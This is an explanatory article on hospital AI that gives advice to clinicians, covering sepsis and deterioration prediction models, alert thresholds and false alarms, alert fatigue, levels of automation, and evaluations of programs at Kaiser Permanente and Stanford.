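# Hospital AI that recommends and leaves the decision to clinicians

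## What hospital AI produces, and who acts on it

Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) in hospitals only gives advice. The software reads a patient's data and produces a risk score, an alert, a draft note or an order awaiting signature, and a doctor, nurse or pharmacist decides what to do about it. Specialists call this clinical decision support. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the hospital's database of notes, results and orders. A system is usually called "human in the loop" if a person must decide before its output affects a patient.

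Such tools have spread quickly. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Among those who answered the question about use, 72% had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Another 9% did not know which tools their practice offered. The AMA's press release (2026) added the two groups together and reported that 81% of physicians use AI, which is a slight overstatement. The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%, while 17% of physicians used AI to help with diagnosis. Only about a quarter of the respondents worked in hospitals, so the figures describe American medicine as a whole better than they describe hospitals. Nurses seem to use AI less than physicians do. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands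 Clinical AI Agent to nurses* cites a 2026 Elsevier report in which 41% of nurses and 57% of physicians used AI tools for work.

### The software, and how to read its accuracy

A risk model estimates the probability of an event from measurements such as pulse, temperature and blood results. Its developers fit it to the records of past patients with known outcomes. A large language model reads and writes text, and can summarise a chart or draft a discharge letter. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. An agent carries out several steps towards a goal, such as reading a chart, checking a guideline and preparing an order. Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. TechTarget describes Oracle Health's "agent" for nurses as responding to voice commands, summarising the patient's history and filing what the nurse dictates.

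Many risk models predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, also supplies a sepsis model, and 731 US hospitals were using its second version by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

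Studies of this kind often report three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have, or will have, the condition. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%, so the model missed four in ten cases. Specificity ranged from 83% to 96%, but positive predictive value was only 13% to 26% because patients without sepsis vastly outnumber those with it.

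### One patient, four endings

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman arrives in the emergency department confused, with a fast pulse and a slight fever. Hallie Prescott, co-chair of the 2026 international sepsis guideline, explains in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Key Updates for the 2026 Adult Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines* (2026) that confusion is common in sepsis and that patients do not always give a clear history of a worsening infection. A nurse enters the woman's vital signs. Epic's model computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but in the first hour the score is unreliable until the blood count results come back. At the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the diagnostic criteria during that period.

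When the blood count arrives, the patient's score rises to 30. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. With those thresholds, her score would trigger an alert at only the first two.

In the simplest arrangement, the score appears in the patient's chart, and whoever opens the chart decides whether it matters. If nobody looks, the software only computes another score 15 minutes later. The score itself does nothing that would need to be undone, but time lost before treatment can't be recovered. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a study of 29,647 patients, linked timely antibiotics to lower mortality at 30 days. The evidence is observational, since researchers can hardly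 randomise patients to wait for treatment.

A hospital can go further and have the score prompt the nurse and doctor to confer. Sepsis specialists call this a huddle, a bedside meeting of the people already caring for the patient: her nurse, the charge nurse, the physician and possibly the unit's pharmacist. In a "code sepsis", a dedicated response team also comes. The 2026 guideline recommends such protocols conditionally, which Prescott explains means they should be the default, with room for exceptions.

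The prompt does not specify a treatment. If the group thinks the patient probably has sepsis, the guideline recommends antibiotics within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and she is not in shock, the group has up to three hours to look for other explanations, and then the physician decides. If nobody comes to the bedside, her care continues as before unless the hospital has assigned someone to follow up on unanswered prompts. A huddle over a false alarm wastes several people's time but does not affect the patient.

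The software can also fill in the antibiotic order and leave it for a clinician to sign. *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection* describes an early, similar design, a hospital alert that began running in May 2013. The alert went to the responsible clinician, who had to confirm that infection was the cause, and it opened a standard set of sepsis orders on the screen. With a pre-filled order, the person who signs makes the decision. An unsigned order has no effect, so the default is again no treatment. The clinician can change the drug or delete the order before signing, and may have a few minutes to cancel it afterwards. Nobody can remove the drug once it is in the patient's vein. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients suffering from infections* lists kidney damage, allergic reactions and *Clostridioides difficile*, a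 gut infection, among the hazards of unnecessary antibiotics.

Finally, the software can place the order, though the documented example is a blood test rather than an antibiotic. *Early hemodynamic assessment using NICOM in patients at risk of developing Sepsis* describes an emergency department where, in 2014 and 2015, a triage protocol automatically ordered a test for lactate, whose level in the blood helps to show how ill a patient with sepsis is. The protocol applied to patients who could wait between 20 minutes and two hours for treatment, had at least two abnormal vital signs and gave one of 50 listed complaints that suggest infection. The aim was to have a result early in case a patient got worse in the waiting room.

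The people who wrote the protocol decided in advance to order that test for everyone who fit it, so no clinician made the decision for that patient. Unlike a recommendation, the order goes ahead if nobody responds. This hardly matters for a blood test, since a nurse can cancel it or a doctor can disregard the result. But an antibiotic ordered the same way could reach the patient before anyone had asked whether she needed it.

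### In, on and out of the loop

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls an arrangement "human in the loop" if a person reviews and approves the software's recommendation before anything happens. In a "human on the loop" arrangement, the software acts by itself while a person supervises and steps in if necessary. In a "human out of the loop" arrangement, the software decides and acts without review. The score, the huddle and the unsigned order all have a human in the loop. The automatic lactate test has a human on the loop if someone watches those orders and can stop them in time, and a human out of the loop otherwise.

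American billing rules divide the field differently. Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) is the AMA's catalogue of codes for medical services, which US doctors and hospitals use when they bill. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts AI by what the software puts out and the role that output has in care:

- Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or category and without drawing a conclusion. A physician or other qualified professional has to interpret the data and report on them.
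- Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score or an index, that contributes to managing the patient. It still offers no conclusion of its own.
- Autonomous software interprets the data independently and arrives at a diagnosis or a specific recommendation, or goes on to start the treatment.

The National Law Review gives an example from the code set for each of three categories of AI: an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram (assistive), an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries (augmentative) and an analysis of retinal images (autonomous).

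In a billing document, "autonomous" can describe software that still involves a physician, because the AMA divides the term into three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software acts on its own, but only after someone has had a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, it starts managing the patient automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. The sepsis score would therefore probably count as augmentative, while the antibiotic order awaiting a signature looks like Level I autonomous, even though it has a human in the loop by AMIA's definition.

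"Human in the loop" is a vague term. It covers both a physician who notices the score, examines the patient, reads her medication list and calls her daughter, and one who signs the prepared order in two seconds between other patients. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and proposes extending it beyond the bedside to the people who design a tool, approve its use and monitor it afterwards. In a *Lancet* viewpoint excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) often reduce the review to a formality.

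Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for meaningful oversight: the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. A clinician who signs off on a recommendation in two seconds meets the last two at best. These conditions are a better guide than the label "human in the loop" because a hospital can check each of them on a particular ward at a particular hour.

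### Why hospitals stop at a recommendation

One reason is that a score leaves out things a person at the bedside can find out. *Linezolid‐Associated Lactic Acidosis Triggering a Sepsis Alert* reports on a woman who was taking the antibiotic linezolid for a bone infection in her foot. The drug raised her lactate, which set off the hospital's sepsis alert. Her doctors kept her on linezolid for three more days to finish the course, partly because they had trouble placing an intravenous line and partly because she preferred oral antibiotics. Her lactate was normal at follow-up. Software that responded to the alert by ordering intravenous antibiotics would have treated her for the wrong condition and gone against her wishes.

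Patients also seem to want a clinician overseeing the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to do so. The survey covered one specialty and asked about a procedure rather than a drug order.

Under the law, a qualified person generally has to answer for treatment. Hospitals also have to consider their staff. In the AMA survey, 85% of physicians wanted either to be consulted about the adoption of AI in their practice or to be responsible for it, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned that students and junior doctors would lose skills. Doctors have a professional interest in who makes the decision, but a hospital that ignores them will end up with tools that nobody uses.

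Clinicians need time to read each recommendation, and even a correct one does no good until someone acts on it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* found that of 659 children with a sepsis alert at admission, staff formally managed 8.2% as having sepsis. Many of the other alerts may have been false alarms that staff were right to dismiss, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many were cases that staff missed. Late responses may lead to deaths. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the two groups of patients.

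A more basic objection is that the human may make the result worse. AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026). Those tasks resemble board examinations, where all the relevant facts are on the page. In the linezolid case, somebody had to put together a drug's side effect, a difficult vein and a patient's preference. It is therefore still unclear how much weight the test results deserve on a ward, but the US federal government is already putting money and staff behind AI agents that diagnose patients and prescribe treatment. Jewett reports this in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns*, adding that some officials worry that the evidence of safety is too thin.

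## When a tool alerts staff, and whom it alerts

A risk model scores every patient around the clock, so someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Hospitals usually choose it themselves. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each customer sets its own threshold for the sepsis model, and that a lower threshold gives earlier alerts. A lower threshold also gives more false alerts. The increase depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on prevalence, the share of patients who have or will develop the condition.

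### The arithmetic of a threshold

Among N patients, N × prevalence will have the condition, and the tool flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The other N × (1 − prevalence) patients will not have it, and the tool wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels out N and leaves:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

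Suppose that 20 of 1,000 inpatients will deteriorate, and a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20 and misses four. It also flags 10% of the 980 patients who will not deteriorate, which adds 98 false alerts. Of the 114 alerts, 16 (14%) are correct, so staff handle about seven alerts for each correct one. If a nurse needs five minutes per alert to open the chart and look at the patient, the 114 alerts take nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes per correct alert.

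Moving the threshold changes sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 80% | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% | 17.8 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% | 9.5 hours |
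| Higher | 60% | 95% | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% | 5.1 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the lower one catches two more patients but adds 100 alerts. That is 50 alerts for each extra patient, far more than the average of seven. Moving from the middle threshold to the higher one saves more than four hours of work, but four more patients deteriorate without a warning. Whether the higher threshold is better depends partly on how many of those four a nurse would have noticed anyway.

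Prevalence matters just as much. In a sicker group, where 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, the same tool at the middle threshold produces 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts are right. A hospital therefore can't expect the positive predictive value from another hospital's study to hold on its own wards.

The five minutes are an assumption, and actual handling times vary widely. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011), one primary care doctor estimated two to three minutes per alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where inpatient staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 pop-up alerts, an average of just under five seconds each. That is too little time to assess a patient, so staff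 presumably clicked through most of those alerts and did nothing else.

### Early warning scores compared

The same trade-offs appear in real data. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran six scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on the ward or moved from the ward to intensive care. Three scores were commercial AI products: eCART (developed at the University of Chicago), the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The other three were simple public scores that give points for abnormal vital signs, including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can work out on paper.

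The usual overall measure of such a score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1. Among the AI products, eCART reached 0.895, the Rothman Index 0.828 and the Epic Deterioration Index 0.808. NEWS, a paper score, reached 0.829, about the same as the Rothman Index and higher than the Epic Deterioration Index.

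The AUC covers all thresholds at once, and a ward has to live with one. Edelson and colleagues matched the scores to the two standard NEWS thresholds, 5 for moderate risk and 7 for high risk:

| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 22 hours |
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 31 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 31 hours |
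| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |

At the moderate threshold, eCART caught about as many deteriorating patients as NEWS while alerting on 41,540 fewer patients overall. Raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 cut the number of stays with an alert by more than half, but it also lost 2,817 of 14,055 true cases and shortened the median warning from 31 hours to 8. Part of that drop comes from counting missed cases as zero hours of warning. Stanford set its alert threshold on the Epic index at 65, which would have caught only 30% of the deteriorations in the Yale data.

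Nobody knows how far in advance a tool should alert staff. Edelson and colleagues cite evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration, so one hour of warning looks too short. But if the alert comes very early, the nurse who responds may find that the patient looks well and there is nothing to treat.

Edelson and Churpek, who helped run this comparison, both hold a patent on eCART, the score that came first, and Edelson also holds equity in the company AgileMD. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored data, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores had run live, where clinicians could see and act on them. In two of three earlier studies that Edelson and colleagues discuss, the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS. The ranking may well change from one hospital to the next. There is still a case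 for testing a commercial score against a free one before relying on it, whichever does better.

### Epic's sepsis model, first and second versions

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on before anyone outside the company had published a large test. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. The most damaging result was that the model picked out only 183 patients whom doctors had been slow to treat, 7% of all the sepsis cases, because these are the patients a warning is supposed to help.

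Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the start of sepsis differently, using billing codes. The first version of the tool also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, and so learns little from a score that rises in response.

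The second version of the Epic sepsis model came out in 2022, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions side by side at four health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis, about half the new version's share. The new version's correct alerts also came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Criticism of the model based on the 2021 figures is therefore out of date for hospitals that have upgraded, but more than 100 organizations had not upgraded by August 2025.

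A meta-analysis from Northwell Health, which TechTarget covered in 2026, found that Epic's sepsis model had an average AUC of only 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies it included had tested first-generation models.

Most of the new model's alerts are still false, and the share depends on what counts as a correct alert. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate four to eight alerts per true case if an alert is correct when sepsis begins at any later point in the stay. The number is 21 to 35 if sepsis has to begin within 12 hours, which is probably the period that matters more to a nurse who has just received an alert.

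Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied this gap at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine near Boston, where the untuned model ran silently during 31,951 hospitalizations. When judged once per stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and, at Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, gave six false alerts for every true one. When each prediction was judged over the following eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

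Much of the difference comes from the way researchers usually score a whole stay. For a patient who develops sepsis, they take the highest score in the hours just before onset and ignore false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they take the highest score from the entire stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly (after a median of 4.7 hours at Tufts), so they have little time to set off a false alarm. The per-stay figure is useful for deciding which patients to put on a watchlist, but less useful for judging what it is like to receive the alerts.

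### Repeat alerts

A patient whose score stays above the threshold can set off a new alert every 15 minutes. One remedy is to mute the alert for some hours after it first appears. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. The researchers recommended that hospitals adopt a strategy of this kind.

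Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute and got a more worrying result. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Scores at Tufts crossed the threshold most often in the first two hours after arrival, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12. A false alarm on arrival could therefore silence the software during the hours when the patient was most likely to become septic. The two results are compatible because Wong and colleagues measured how many alerts a mute removes, while the Tufts researchers measured which ones. A mute that lifts when the score climbs well above its earlier level might avoid the problem, but neither team tested one.

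### Interruptions, overrides and fatigue

An interruptive alert covers the screen with a box until the user responds, while a passive alert sits in the chart. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted 51 million alert events at Mayo Clinic's hospitals between January and June 2023, and 92.7% of them were passive or never appeared on a screen. The rest came from about 1,500 interruptive alerts. Eleven of these produced almost half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the others about 75% of the time.

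These counts leave out warnings about drug interactions and allergies. For medication alerts, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90%. The most frequent alerts at Mayo also came from fixed rules, not risk models. But an AI alert appears on the same screen, to staff who have spent the morning dismissing other alerts.

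An override isn't necessarily a mistake. Mayo's most frequent alert reminded physicians to verify the medicines a patient took before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time, because physicians often opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Old entries in the patient's problem list, such as depression, triggered an alert about suicidal thoughts regardless of the reason for admission, and its override rate was 98%. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) argues for the same reason that hospitals should not equate overrides with fatigue or unsafe care. An override rate of 95% shows that an alert is not working, but not whether the fault lies with the alert or with the staff.

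Alerts can also go wrong without any change to the software. An alert at Mayo warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, just after the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic.

The best-known study of whether the number of alerts makes people stop responding comes from primary care, not hospitals. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than a million reminders that 112 clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders they had already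 seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over the months, as they would have if clinicians simply got used to them.

However, Ancker and colleagues cite an influential systematic review that found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. Their own study was observational, and clinicians who get more reminders may get worse ones. But they also cite research in which override rates fell after a hospital or clinic removed irrelevant alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff deliberately switched the alarms off.

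It is hard to tell whether staff dislike getting many alerts or getting bad ones. The distinction matters less when choosing a threshold, because a lower threshold normally brings both more alerts and a smaller share of correct ones.

*Alert Fatigue*, a primer on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, relays a suggestion that only severe alerts should interrupt clinicians. Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appear when they open a chart, because they have opened it to do something else.

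### Who gets the alert

Bedside nurses are often poor recipients for alerts, though they are the obvious choice. Escobar, Liu and colleagues cite a hospital study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of NEWS, in which nurses largely ignored the alerts and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed. Hospitals have tried other recipients. At four of the seven Yale hospitals, alerts went to the phones of rapid response nurses, who go to deteriorating patients anywhere in the building. With CHARTwatch, a Canadian system described in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, charge nurses also used the risk information to assign nurses to patients.

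Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, went furthest in keeping alerts away from the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its Northern California program, the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the program's model estimates a ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%. At this threshold, the model catches 49% of cases and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

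During a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. Kaiser then hid them from hospital staff to prevent alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses at a remote site now receive the alerts and review the patient's chart. They contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who does a structured assessment of the patient and calls the physician. The physician decides whether to start a rescue plan, which can include a move to intensive care, and whether to request an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurses keep monitoring the patient and check that staff complete the agreed steps. The rapid response nurses work around the clock and have no assigned patients, so an alert does not take them away from other patients.

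Kaiser introduced the program at its other 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues could therefore compare patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals using the program with patients who would have set off an alert at hospitals still waiting for it, or in the year before it began. The first group had 15,487 hospitalizations and the second had 28,462. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the patients in the program had died, against 20.4% in the comparison group. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, other conditions and the general trend over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.90. The researchers estimated that the program prevented about 520 deaths a year, though the interval runs from 209 to 831. Patients in the program also spent less time in hospital and went to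 intensive care less often.

Attention to flagged patients did not appear to come at the expense of the others. Among the 504,889 hospitalizations without an alert, mortality was no higher under the program (relative risk 0.97, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.02).

This result is impressive for a model that misses half of all cases, but its cause is unclear. Kaiser randomized the order of only the first three hospitals and scheduled the other 16 for operational and geographic reasons. When Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in care that might explain the lower mortality, they found no clinically significant differences in vital sign checks, treatments or decisions about resuscitation. They could not rule out that the hospitals had improved in general during those years. They also cite an earlier, much smaller randomized trial of deterioration alerts, which found shorter stays but no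 fall in mortality.

Kaiser introduced the model together with remote nurses, dedicated rapid response nurses, staff training and a palliative care pathway. A hospital that buys only a model has little reason to expect the same benefit. It may also be unable to afford the rest, because Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals.

DecenTrialz's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* lists a current intensive care trial at two University of Pittsburgh Medical Center hospitals. An AI model flags unusual decisions by clinicians, and reviewers check each alert before passing it on to the bedside. The investigators plan to enrol 3,000 patients by June 2027.

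## Prompts that start a discussion among staff

Some hospital software only prompts staff to talk to each other, such as by calling a sepsis huddle, and leaves any action to them. A false alarm wastes little more than their time, so this design can tolerate an inaccurate model better than most. But the patient benefits only if somebody does something useful afterwards, and it is hard to tell whether the prediction or the conversation helped.

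### Stanford's huddle

The best-documented case is Stanford Hospital in California, where a project team began in 2020 by asking why patients on ordinary wards got worse without anyone stepping in. Shieh, Smith and Westphal list two causes in *AI and Collaborative Workflows Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration*. Sometimes staff overlooked the signs among hundreds of data points. At other times someone noticed them, but the team disagreed about how serious they were and had no agreed procedure to follow. Stanford Medicine's own case study, *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023), adds that nurses and other non-physicians often did not feel able to act when the team disagreed.

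Stanford chose the Epic Deterioration Index largely because it was easy to connect to the hospital's records. The index turns 31 measurements into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It did worse than a paper score at Yale, and its results at Stanford were also modest. The team wanted 6 to 18 hours' warning so that staff could respond, and the index's AUC for that task was 0.71 on 6,232 past hospital stays. At a threshold of 65, the index flagged 155 patients, of whom 31 (one in five) went on to need intensive care, a rapid response team or resuscitation in that period. It missed another 121 who did, so it caught about one case in five. The team showed these figures to a group of clinicians, and most still wanted the alert, though not as a replacement for their existing checks.

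When a patient's score reaches 65, a flag appears in the electronic health record, and the patient's nurse and covering junior doctors get an alert on their phones. The phone alert goes out only the first time the index flags the patient in any 24 hours. It gives the risk (more than 20% over the next 6 to 18 hours) and includes an instruction to contact the charge nurse and the patient's doctors as soon as possible. The nurse and the charge nurse then assess the patient and decide whether the alert makes sense.

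Within two hours, the nurse and the doctors hold a huddle at the bedside or by phone. They follow SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a common script for clinical conversations. The nurse explains that the patient is at high risk, the group discusses the nurse's concerns and the likely causes, and then they choose a response from a list:

- assess the risk that food or fluid will enter the lungs
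- move the patient to a higher level of care
- write new orders
- discuss the goals of care, or hold a family meeting
- ask for a specialist, the intensive care team or a critical care response nurse
- continue to monitor without any change
- do something else, with a comment

None of these is compulsory. Physicians often complained that they learned nothing new from the alert. Stanford Medicine replies that physicians who knew about a risk often had not done the tasks it called for. The team therefore holds the huddle whether or not it agrees with the prediction. In Armitage's *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (2024), Ron Li, a leader of the project, calls the intervention "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened".

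In the pilot, staff documented the workflow about 70% of the time, below Stanford's 80% target. Of 52 nurses surveyed, 30 responded. Nearly all of them thought it added value, and about nine in ten said it changed how they cared for patients. Bedside nurses checked flagged patients more often or more thoroughly, and charge nurses adjusted patient assignments. The alert may therefore have helped some patients before a huddle or without one.

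### Patients on either side of the threshold

Stanford reported that emergencies on the pilot wards fell by 20%. That figure compares weekly averages before and after the launch, with no comparison group, during a pandemic that kept changing who was in hospital. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) is a much better evaluation. It covers 9,938 patients on four general medical wards between January 2021 and November 2022.

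Simply comparing patients who triggered an alert with those who did not would be useless, since the first group was sicker. Gallo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity, which takes advantage of an arbitrary cut-off. A patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.2, and a slightly different pulse reading could have swapped them. Only the second triggers an alert. If outcomes jump at exactly that point, the alert and what followed it are the likely cause:

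Effect at the threshold = escalation rate just above 65 − escalation rate just below 65

An escalation here means a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The researchers took each patient's highest score before any escalation and fitted one straight line to the patients below the threshold of 65 and another to those above. They gave more weight to patients closer to the threshold, using the formula 1 − |score − 65| ÷ 7. For example, a patient who peaked at 66 had a weight of 6/7. Patients seven or more points away had no weight, which left 963 patients in the analysis. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at 65.

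The escalation rate was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold (95% confidence interval, 0.8 to 20.1 points lower). Armitage's article reports this as a 10.4% decrease, which understates the drop. If 30% of such patients would otherwise have had an escalation, a 10.4-point drop would leave 19.6%, a reduction of about a third.

Gallo and colleagues checked for the obvious ways the method could fail. Scores did not bunch on one side of the threshold, and patients on the two sides were similar in age and in their other illnesses. The researchers also ran the analysis on patients whose scores the software had computed but not shown to anyone. They found no significant jump at the threshold, and the estimate was slightly higher (2.7 points) rather than lower. The drop therefore doesn't seem to be a quirk of the index.

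The result is still fragile. When the researchers added patients more than nine points from the threshold, the confidence interval included zero. Neither intensive care transfers nor the combination of rapid response calls and cardiac arrests fell significantly when analysed separately. Deaths in hospital were 0.4 points lower, but the interval ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. The study detected no effect on deaths, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable one in either direction.

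The estimate also applies only to patients near a score of 65. Every patient on these wards who reached 80 was above the alert threshold, so there is no similar group without alerts to compare them with. Of the 771 patients who reached the threshold, 421 (55%) peaked above 72, outside the range the study analysed. Gallo and colleagues suggest that staff may already recognise that those patients are deteriorating, which would make an alert redundant. Patients with much lower scores may be at so little risk that there is nothing for a huddle to prevent. A hospital therefore can't use the estimate to predict what would happen if it set the threshold at 50.

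An escalation isn't quite the same as harm, either. The huddle's responses include moving a patient to a higher level of care and sending a critical care nurse to visit. A well-judged early transfer to intensive care counts as an escalation and makes the program look worse. If the nurse's visit replaces a call to the rapid response team, the program looks better even though the patient's condition is the same.

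Li concludes that an algorithm "doesn't have to be perfect for it to be effective", which is reasonable given that four in five alerts were false in the validation data. But Gallo and colleagues evaluated the model, the alert and the huddle together. Nobody has compared these huddles with ones triggered by a free paper score or by a nurse's own worry, and either might work just as well.

No other hospital seems to have repeated the Stanford analysis. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for a further study of the workflow, but again at Stanford. Evidence from other warning systems is encouraging. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning score based on nurses' real-time documentation. In-hospital mortality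 was 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. This evidence is stronger than Stanford's, but it is for a different score and doesn't isolate the effect of a conversation.

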